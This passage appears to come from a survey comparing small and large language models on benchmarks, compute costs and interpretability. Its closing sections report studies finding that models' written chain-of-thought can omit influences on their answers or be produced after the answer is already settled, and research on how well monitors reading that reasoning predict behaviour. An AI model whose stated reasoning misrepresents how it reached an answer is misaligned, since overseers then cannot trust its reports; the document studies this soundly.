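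The 2026 results look similar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten models from the 10-million-word leaderboard as of 8 September. They score between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test where guessing gives 50%. On everyday physical reasoning they score 36% to 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. On a test of tracking objects as they are moved between boxes, they score 17% to 29%. Guessing would give 20% if this test has five possible answers, as the previous year's version did. Small models trained on little text therefore learn a good deal of grammar before they learn much about the world.

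The models do better with more training text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores then posted in the competition's multilingual track were 80.75% for English, with about 100 million words of training text, and 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, with 50 million each. For Romanian, *BLiMP-RO* (2026) found that each tenfold increase in training text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. The Romanian models still struggled with some constructions, including those that test which noun a word like "himself" can refer to.

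### Classification and extraction

Small models have the clearest advantage in sorting texts into categories and extracting facts from them. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Justin Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned ten open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on each of 31 tasks, producing 310 specialised models. On average, these scored 10 points higher than GPT-4, which was then at or near the frontier, and 224 of the 310 beat it. GPT-4 won on six tasks, mainly broad ones such as general knowledge and programming.

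In 2023, Urchade Zaratiana and colleagues built GLiNER, an extraction model that marks the words in a passage that name something of a requested type, such as a politician or a chemical. It can't write text. On seven datasets it hadn't trained on, the 300-million-parameter version beat ChatGPT by 13 points, although ChatGPT had labelled GLiNER's training data.

These results compare a fine-tuned small model with a large one that was not fine-tuned, much as Schick and Schütze did. A company could also fine-tune the large model, which might then score higher than the small one. But that would cost more, and if the small model already sorts complaints reliably, a slightly better score may not be worth the money.

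### Translation

The fullest recent evidence comes from translation. *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 200 languages and found that they consistently did badly on languages with little written text. Distillation from a strong teacher, using mostly monolingual text in the target language, often let models with 2 to 3 billion parameters match or beat systems with up to 70 billion. The student models also kept their other abilities.

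Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) at Meta reached a similar result in *Omnilingual MT*. They trained versions of Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to translate more than 1,600 languages. They scored translations with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a human one. The table shows results on a test covering 275 languages. The last column averages the scores for translation into and out of English.

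| Model | Parameters | English into well-resourced languages | English into low-resource languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA | 1 billion | 56.5 | 25.1 | 33.5 |
| OMT-LLaMA | 3 billion | 59.4 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| OMT-LLaMA | 8 billion | 60.7 | 30.8 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 60.2 | 23.7 | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 63.6 | 26.0 | 34.5 |

Alastruey and colleagues conclude that all their models match or exceed Llama 3 70B. That is true on average, but the 1-billion-parameter model leads because of its results on less common languages. Someone translating from English into a major language would do better with either of the large models. Llama 3 70B also dates from 2024, and the comparison included no closed frontier models. Human judges preferred the specialised models to other open systems in 44 of 57 language pairs.

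A fairer test gives both models the same training. Google did this with TranslateGemma, a version of Gemma 3 tuned for translation. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) uses MetricX, which estimates translation errors, so lower scores are better. The tuned 12-billion-parameter model scored 3.60 and the untuned 27-billion-parameter model scored 4.04, so tuning helped slightly more here than doubling the size. But the larger model kept its lead when it was tuned too, scoring 3.09.

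*EnSiTa* (2026) shows why comparing small models with an untuned large one can be misleading. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B translated from Sinhala into English worse than the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions, probably because it added chatty remarks and formatting. After fine-tuning on government documents in English, Sinhala and Tamil, the larger Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. A 600-million-parameter model designed for translation scored 56.0, between the 4-billion-parameter Gemma (54.6) and the 12-billion-parameter one (57.1).

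Specialisation can also matter more than size when both developers have worked on translation. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports English-to-Czech scores of 88.1 for Tencent's Hunyuan-MT-7B and 83.1 for Tower-Plus-72B. A 9-billion-parameter Tower model does slightly better than the 72-billion-parameter one.

Among general models, size matters most for less common languages. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. As size increased, an automatic quality score rose from 80 to 85 to 87 for English to Arabic and from 59 to 81 to 87 for English to Azerbaijani. A small general model can look almost as good as a large one if the test covers only major languages. In *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*,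 Lothritz (2025) found that large models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 typically scored high on Luxembourgish language exams, while smaller ones did poorly.

Compressing a large translation model also reduces its quality. In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta distilled a 54-billion-parameter mixture of experts into dense models with 1.3 billion and 615 million parameters, which scored 1.4 and 3.7 points lower on chrF++ than the original. The larger of the two came close to the original's score with about a fortieth of its parameters.

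### Knowledge and reasoning tests

In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) compared distilled models with larger ones by combining their own tests with published scores. They used the GPQA Diamond science questions and the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 30.4 | 10 |
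| Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | 49 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 46.7 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 62 | 76 |
| Qwen3 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 billion | 61.1 | 86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 71.1 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 685 billion | 81 | 91.4 |

Distillation let a Llama model with 8 billion parameters outperform one with 70 billion, but the larger model had no training in long reasoning. When distilled from the same teacher, the larger model scored 65.2 on GPQA and 70 on AIME, again well ahead of the smaller one.

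The Qwen results are more mixed. Learning from DeepSeek raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by ten points but barely changed its science score, which stayed 20 points below the teacher's. Wani and colleagues count the ordinary Qwen3 8B as undistilled, but Alibaba had already distilled it from larger Qwen models, so the comparison is between models distilled from different teachers. They also say the DeepSeek-distilled model surpasses Qwen3-235B at mathematics, but the difference is 0.3 points on the AIME, or about a tenth of one of its 30 questions.

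Small models have improved further since then. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a model from early 2026 that runs on a laptop, scores about 82% on GPQA Diamond by the company's own figures. This is slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, but Qwen3.5-9B still gets almost three times as many questions wrong as GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3.

### The 2,000-fold saving

The main claim by Wani and colleagues is that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model takes over 2,000 times less compute than training an ordinary one. They calculate this as

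saving = (6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion) / (2 × 685 billion × 600 million + 6 × 8 billion × 600 million) ≈ 2,000

The top line is the cost of training Qwen3 8B from scratch on 36 trillion tokens. The bottom line is the combined cost of generating 600 million tokens of answers with DeepSeek-R1 and training the student on them.

But the student, Qwen3 8B, had already been through the pretraining in the top line, which the bottom line leaves out. With that included, the distilled model takes about 0.05% more compute than the ordinary one, not counting the 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations that the researchers estimate for training the teacher. The bottom line's figure is right only for someone who downloads the teacher and the student for free and wants to improve the student.

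Even as an estimate of the extra compute, the figure is rough. The researchers count all the teacher's parameters, but DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion for each token, so they overestimate the compute needed to run it by a factor of about 18. On the other hand, they assume an average of 750 tokens per example, and R1 often writes thousands to solve one hard problem.

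### Recalling facts

Small models do worst on factual recall, as one would expect if each parameter can hold only a couple of bits of knowledge. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 gives scores for several model sizes on SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one correct answer each, and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | SimpleQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 75.6 |
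| Gemma 3 12B | 6.3 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.0 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44.3 | 91.8 |

The 27-billion-parameter model nearly matched Google's best model of the time at mathematics but answered less than a quarter as many factual questions correctly. A user who saw only the mathematics scores would overestimate its factual knowledge.

Microsoft acknowledged the same weakness in Phi-3-mini. The model rivalled GPT-3.5 overall, but it correctly answered 64% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 86% for GPT-3.5. Microsoft thought a search engine could make up for this.

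### Long documents

Many small models now accept very long texts, but they don't necessarily use them well. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 gives results on RULER, a test in which models answer questions about information hidden in a long text. The models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

| Text length in tokens | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 97.7 |
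| 32,000 | 87.8 | 91.2 | 95.1 |
| 128,000 | 66.0 | 77.4 | 90.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter model was less than three points behind one almost 60 times its size on a text of a few pages, but 25 points behind on a text as long as a novel. Google's Gemma 4 models, from 2026, show a similar gap on a harder test, in which the model must find a particular passage among several near-identical ones in 128,000 tokens. The 31-billion-parameter model got about 66% and the 8-billion-parameter E4B about 25%.

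For a firm that checks contracts, document length may matter more than the model's general ability. Software can cut a long contract into sections and give them to a small model one at a time. This works for finding a clause, but less well for noticing that two distant clauses contradict each other.

### Work in many steps

Small errors add up over the many steps of an agentic task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes 50 of them without a mistake 61% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 8%. Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, but noticing them also takes ability.

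τ²-bench tests such work by having a model talk to a simulated customer, follow a company's rules and change its records with software tools. By Google's figures, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 completed about 77% of the tasks, E4B about 42%, and a version about half E4B's size, E2B, about 25%. Size isn't the whole explanation. Alibaba reports about 79% for Qwen3.5-9B, which would put it level with the larger Gemma model. The two companies may have set up the test differently, but the result also suggests that training a model to use tools can make up for a lot of parameters.

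Customer service is quite favourable for a small model because it involves few tools and the rules are written down. A model working on a large software project has to choose what to read and keep track of much more information, so small models' weaknesses on long documents also affect their performance.

### When a home computer can run a frontier model

Another way to measure the gap is in time. In 2025, Epoch AI asked how long it takes a model that runs on a single gaming graphics card to match the best model in the world. It considered Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and costs under $2,500. With parameters stored at about 4 bits each and room left for 8,000 tokens of text, the card can hold a model with roughly 40 billion parameters. The limit for the earlier RTX 4090 is about 28 billion.

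Epoch AI fitted one line to the scores of the best models that can run on a single graphics card and another to the scores of the best models of any size, then measured the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
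| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from LG that fits on the card, scored 74% in July 2025. The newer small model roughly matched the older large one, but the best models had already reached 87% by that July.

Epoch AI's estimate of what fits on an RTX 5090 is generous for reasoning models. Epoch AI mentions that these can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which would take up about 15 gibibytes of memory instead of 6.6. By its formula, the card would then have room for a model of about 25 billion parameters. The scores also end in August 2025, so they don't show whether the lag has changed in 2026. Osman is less optimistic in a 2026 talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, and forecasts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight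 model, in roughly 18 months.

People sometimes confuse this lag with the shorter one between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This doesn't show that small models are four months behind, because the leading open models are among the largest in existence. Kimi K3, for example, has about 70 times as many parameters as the gaming card can hold.

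### Why equal scores can mislead

All these comparisons depend on the tests, and some problems with tests favour small models in particular. One is contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training. The *LuxMT Technical Report* (2026) describes a Luxembourgish translation model whose developers made their own test because they suspected that the usual one, FLORES-200, was in the training text of existing models.

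Testing models on new questions can show how much contamination matters. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,000 school mathematics problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular test, GSM8K. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi models were among those whose scores fell consistently, while the frontier models of the time did little or no worse. Most of the models whose scores fell could still solve most of the new problems, so contamination had exaggerated a real ability.

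Some tests have also become too easy to separate good models. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so two models that both score above 90% may differ mainly in how they answer the flawed questions. Once large models score near the maximum on a test, small models can close the gap in scores even if the large ones continue to improve at things the test doesn't cover.

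Scores on small tests are noisy. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Qwen3.5-9B leads GPT-OSS-120B by about three questions, which is too few to say which model is better, but the scores are still good evidence that the two are close on this test.

Narrow tuning is harder to detect. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, and that the real lag may therefore be somewhat longer than its figures suggest. A likely example in its data is MiMo RL 0530, a 7.8-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. It scores 60.6% on GPQA Diamond and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scores 60%, so the two look equal on that benchmark alone. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, MiMo scores 58.6% and Claude 77%. Xiaomi may have tuned MiMo for GPQA-style questions, or a small model may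 be able to learn to reason but not to store as much knowledge.

The long lag on LM Arena fits the same explanation, since users type whatever they like, so developers can't prepare for particular questions. Users also reward style, which small models copy easily, as the study of ChatGPT imitations found, but if anything this should have shortened the lag.

A buyer who needs a model for one task can avoid most of these problems. A hospital could test both models on a few hundred of its own recent records, which neither could have been trained on. If it plans to fine-tune either model, it could fine-tune both before comparing them.

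## Whether smaller models of equal performance are easier to interpret

The argument for using small models instead of large ones assumes that they can perform as well and are easier to interpret. The first assumption holds for many narrow tasks. The second is less certain when the models perform equally. Researchers have explained far more of GPT-2 small than of any frontier model, but nobody would use GPT-2 small in place of a frontier model. Small models that match larger ones have to do more with each parameter, which could make them harder to interpret than older models of the same size. Very few studies compare models that perform equally but differ in size, so most of the evidence is indirect.

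### The same loss with fewer neurons

The most direct comparison comes from tiny models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each layer. For each token, it keeps the eight strongest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, which pushes each neuron to specialise.

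In the readability test, GPT-4o mini described what activates a neuron, then used the description to pick out which of 20 new passages activate it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
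| Ordinary, narrowest | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |

The first two models predict text equally well, but the one with an eighth of the neurons is much harder to read. In this case the second step of the argument fails. Width alone doesn't explain the difference, since the ordinary model with 8,192 neurons scored only a little better than the narrower ones. But the extra neurons allow the sparse model to use so few at a time without a higher loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

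loss ∝ M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer and K the number active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. OpenAI's weight-sparse models also became more readable at a given ability by getting wider.

The sparse model's circuits are small. For 15 further prompts, the researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons that kept the next word's probability at 95% or more of its original value. For 14 of the prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12, out of about 41,000 in the model.

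They then trained an ordinary network with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse model's middle layer. It copied the layer closely, but its neurons mixed many roles together. Each original neuron's role was spread mostly across about 20 new ones. The original layer had eight times as many neurons, so each new neuron should carry part of the roles of about 8 × 20 = 160 original ones, and the researchers measured about 150. One new neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". This mixing is called superposition, and here it came from fitting a known set of readable neurons into a smaller network.

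Korznikov and colleagues caution that a model this small has no neurons for abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or links between distant parts of a text. The copy also had to imitate a single layer exactly, whereas a distilled language model can use all its layers differently and might find a tidier solution.

### Narrow models

Other evidence concerns the width of a model's activations rather than its number of neurons. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), Xu tested seven Pythia models and three from other families. The last step of a language model, called the unembedding, turns activations into a score for each token. Xu found that in the middle layers of all ten models, the distances between activations matched the directions that the unembedding relies on better than they matched random directions.

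In the late layers, models up to 1,024 wide gradually lost this organisation during training, even as their loss kept improving, while models at least 2,048 wide kept it. In the narrow models, a few dominant directions had moved away from those the unembedding uses. When Xu removed these dominant directions, the organisation reappeared, so it was still present in the remaining ones. A researcher who compared late activations by distance in such a model might mostly be measuring the few dominant directions.

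We can't learn much from this about the small models companies use. Pythia 410M is 1,024 wide, Pythia 1B is 2,048, and Llama 3 8B is 4,096. In November, Xu also replaced the paper with *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which makes a different claim and leaves the width result out of its main text.

Other studies of width conflict on whether narrow models are messier. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) trained models on artificial languages and measured how much their representations of single words overlapped with their representations of word classes. Overlap grew as layers narrowed, but only in models with a function that sets negative values to zero. By contrast, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that narrower models kept more of the grouping by meaning that forms early in training. *Disentangling Geometry,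 Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) argues that existing measures of a model's geometry mainly reflect training choices, such as how much text the model processes per step. If so, two models of the same width and performance could score quite differently on these measures.

### What a distilled model keeps

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, but doesn't require it to compute them the same way. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, looked for two of GPT-2's known circuits in DistilGPT-2, which has six layers instead of twelve. The first is the indirect object circuit, which makes GPT-2 write "Mary" after "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 chose the right name 95% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Nineteen of the circuit's heads are in GPT-2's upper six layers,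 and no head in DistilGPT-2 had taken over copying the right name.

The second circuit survived distillation but moved to an earlier layer. When a sentence says that a war lasted from 1732 to 17-something, GPT-2 gives more probability to numbers above 32, and an attention head in layer 9 makes the comparison. In DistilGPT-2, a head in layer 4 has almost the same attention pattern (correlation 0.95), and the model puts 75% of its probability on valid years, compared with 86% for GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if the student model has enough layers for its steps. That is plausible, but two circuits in one pair of models are too few to establish it.

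Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the same teacher and student on another task, continuing a sequence of numbers. The student had merged two of the teacher's feed-forward networks into one. The student had attention heads for most of the same jobs as the teacher, but depended on each head much more. The table shows how far performance fell when the researchers disabled each head.

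| Head's job | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |

They found the same pattern in BERT and its student DistilBERT, and in Llama 3.1 8B and its 4-billion-parameter student. On average, disabling one component did 2.6 to 4 times as much damage in the student as in the teacher. Part of this difference is expected because each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so each component would matter twice as much even if the work were spread evenly.

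A student model with fewer backup components is easier to study by ablation, because disabling an important attention head has an obvious effect. This is probably the best mechanistic evidence that small distilled models are easier to interpret. But a component that does two jobs is harder to describe, and a researcher can't assume that an explanation of the teacher applies to the student.

A high score on a general measure of similarity doesn't show that a small model behaves like the larger one. Haskins and Adams devised a score for how alike two models' important components are, and GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 got 0.92 on the indirect object task. Yet their figures imply that DistilGPT-2 scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found. Xu's November paper offers a possible reason. The differences between the few most likely tokens can depend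 on directions in the activations that hardly affect the scores of the vocabulary as a whole. In all ten models Xu tested, changes along these directions affected the prediction several times as much as random changes of the same length. Two sets of activations could therefore be very close and still lead to different words.

DistilGPT-2 is a poor example of a small model that matches a large one, though, because its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) is about 50% higher than GPT-2's. These studies don't show whether a student that identified indirect objects as well as GPT-2 would use a simpler mechanism. Developers may be able to influence which mechanism a student learns. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes training chosen heads in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the heads of a known circuit in an 8-billion-parameter one. If this worked for many circuits, researchers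 could explain each one in the teacher and then check that the student had it.

### Features after quantization and pruning

When a developer compresses an existing model, researchers may already have a dictionary of its features. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether such a dictionary still works on the compressed model. Duan rounded the parameters of Gemma 2 2B to fewer and fewer bits, ran the original and rounded models on the same text, and read both with the same sparse autoencoder. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

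| Bits per parameter | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 28% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text better than the original, although nearly a fifth of its features had changed. At 6 bits the features that failed the test were blurred, and none had a correlation below 0.5. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding. Typical 4-bit models are made with more careful methods, so they may keep more than 12% of their features. Still, a company that studies the full model and sells a quantized one can't rely on similar test scores to show that its explanations apply to both.

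Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that autoencoders trained on the original model could interpret the compressed one with only slightly worse results. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, set half the weights of Gemma 3 1B to zero, and the share of variance that an existing autoencoder failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. But the pruned model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, so it could barely predict text. Good reconstruction of a compressed model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the old explanations still hold.

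Borobia and colleagues also found that rare features survived pruning better than common ones. With 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights removed by one method, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match in a new dictionary, against 15% of the most common fifth. This would help people looking for rare, dangerous behaviour. But if the dictionaries in the pruning comparison began training from the same random values, rare features may have matched because training had hardly changed them. Two dictionaries for the same model matched on fewer than 4% of their features when they began from different random values, while matches between the original and lightly pruned models ran from 50% to 80%. The surviving features were also no more important to the model's output than the ones that disappeared.

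Like rounding, zeroing individual weights leaves just as many neurons to describe, and researchers also have to recheck the descriptions they already have.

### A workspace in some small models

Small models may share some of the structure that helps researchers interpret large ones. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make a model say, revealed unspoken reasoning steps in Claude models. In July 2026, an independent researcher used it on five models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 90 questions that involved an unspoken middle step. For the questions a model got right, the researcher checked whether the lens showed that step and whether swapping the step for another concept changed the answer as expected.

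| Model | Correct answers | Middle step readable | Swap changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 14 | 11 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, base model | 37 | 26 | 18 |

The lens could often read the middle step in GPT-2, but changing that step didn't affect the answer, so the reading didn't explain it. In the Qwen3 models, changing the step often did change the answer. This worked 49% of the time in the base model, not far below the 54% that Anthropic measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 on different questions. Size is unlikely to explain the difference between the families, because the larger GPT-2 model answered more questions correctly than the smallest Qwen3 model and still showed no effect. Something about newer models seems to matter more, but the two families differ in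 data, design and tokenizer, and the counts are tiny.

None of the five models could reliably report what was in its workspace. In 14 attempts, each model gave at most one valid answer that the lens had already found in its middle layers. Researchers may therefore be able to find reasoning in a small model's activations that they couldn't learn about by asking the model.

### Written reasoning by model size

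Most users will never look at a model's activations, but many can read its chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depend on this reasoning. They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer depends on the content of the reasoning, cutting it short or adding a mistake should often change the answer, while rewording it should not.

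One study compared models of different sizes by counting how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, reasoning changed the answer most often at 13 billion. On most tasks it changed fewer answers in larger models, presumably because they could often answer correctly without it. In those cases, their written reasoning was a poor guide to how they had reached the answer.

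Oliver Bentham and colleagues found a problem with this measure in 2024. A weak model that chooses option A whatever the question will give the same answer with or without reasoning, which makes its reasoning look irrelevant. Once they corrected for such biases, small models appeared much more faithful, but the measure then closely tracked accuracy, so it was unclear whether it still measured faithfulness. The literature remains divided, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also cites work that found larger models generally more faithful.

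Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through up to 24 swaps, writing down the contents after each. Xin replaced one of the written states with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model worked from the altered state, its answer depended on the written steps.

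Across 25 models, larger ones followed the altered step more often. In the Qwen3 models, the rate rose from about 17% at 0.6 billion parameters to nearly 100% at 14 billion. But the rate depended mostly on how well a model could do the task. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B tracked the boxes about equally well, and both followed the altered step 85% of the time. Neither size had an advantage in this comparison, which is one of the few at equal performance.

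The results may also explain why Lanham and colleagues found the opposite trend. None of Xin's models could reliably handle four or more swaps without writing down the steps, so the reasoning was necessary. With only two swaps, larger Qwen3 models could solve more of the problems without written reasoning, with the share rising from 9% to 58% as size increased. Larger models can do more tasks without written reasoning, and on those tasks the reasoning they write reveals less. Xin tested one artificial task on models of at most 14 billion parameters, with their long reasoning mode switched off.

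*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found signs of unnecessary reasoning in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU questions, probes could often predict the final answer from the activations well before the written reasoning revealed it. The gap between what the activations and the text revealed was smaller in smaller models, especially in the first half of the reasoning. For questions a large model can answer from memory, a smaller model's written reasoning may therefore be a better record of how it reached its answer.

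A model's written reasoning can leave out an important influence on its answer, even when the answer depends on that reasoning. Researchers test for this by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 open reasoning models and found that active parameter count explained only 7% of the variation in faithfulness. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which tested whether the written steps were necessary, also found that size did not predict faithfulness. In its sample, the best predictor was reinforcement learning for reasoning. On this evidence, how a model was trained and how it performs on faithfulness tests are better guides to faithful reasoning than its parameter count.

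The best evidence for choosing a smaller model comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. It measured how well a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can predict properties of the model's behaviour. Longer reasoning generally made prediction easier. A smaller model that reasoned for long enough to reach similar capability to a larger model that reasoned briefly was easier to monitor, but needed more computation in total. A hospital could reasonably accept the extra computation to get reasoning its staff can check. However, the advantage comes from having more of the work written down, and the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model's neurons or circuits are easier to explain.
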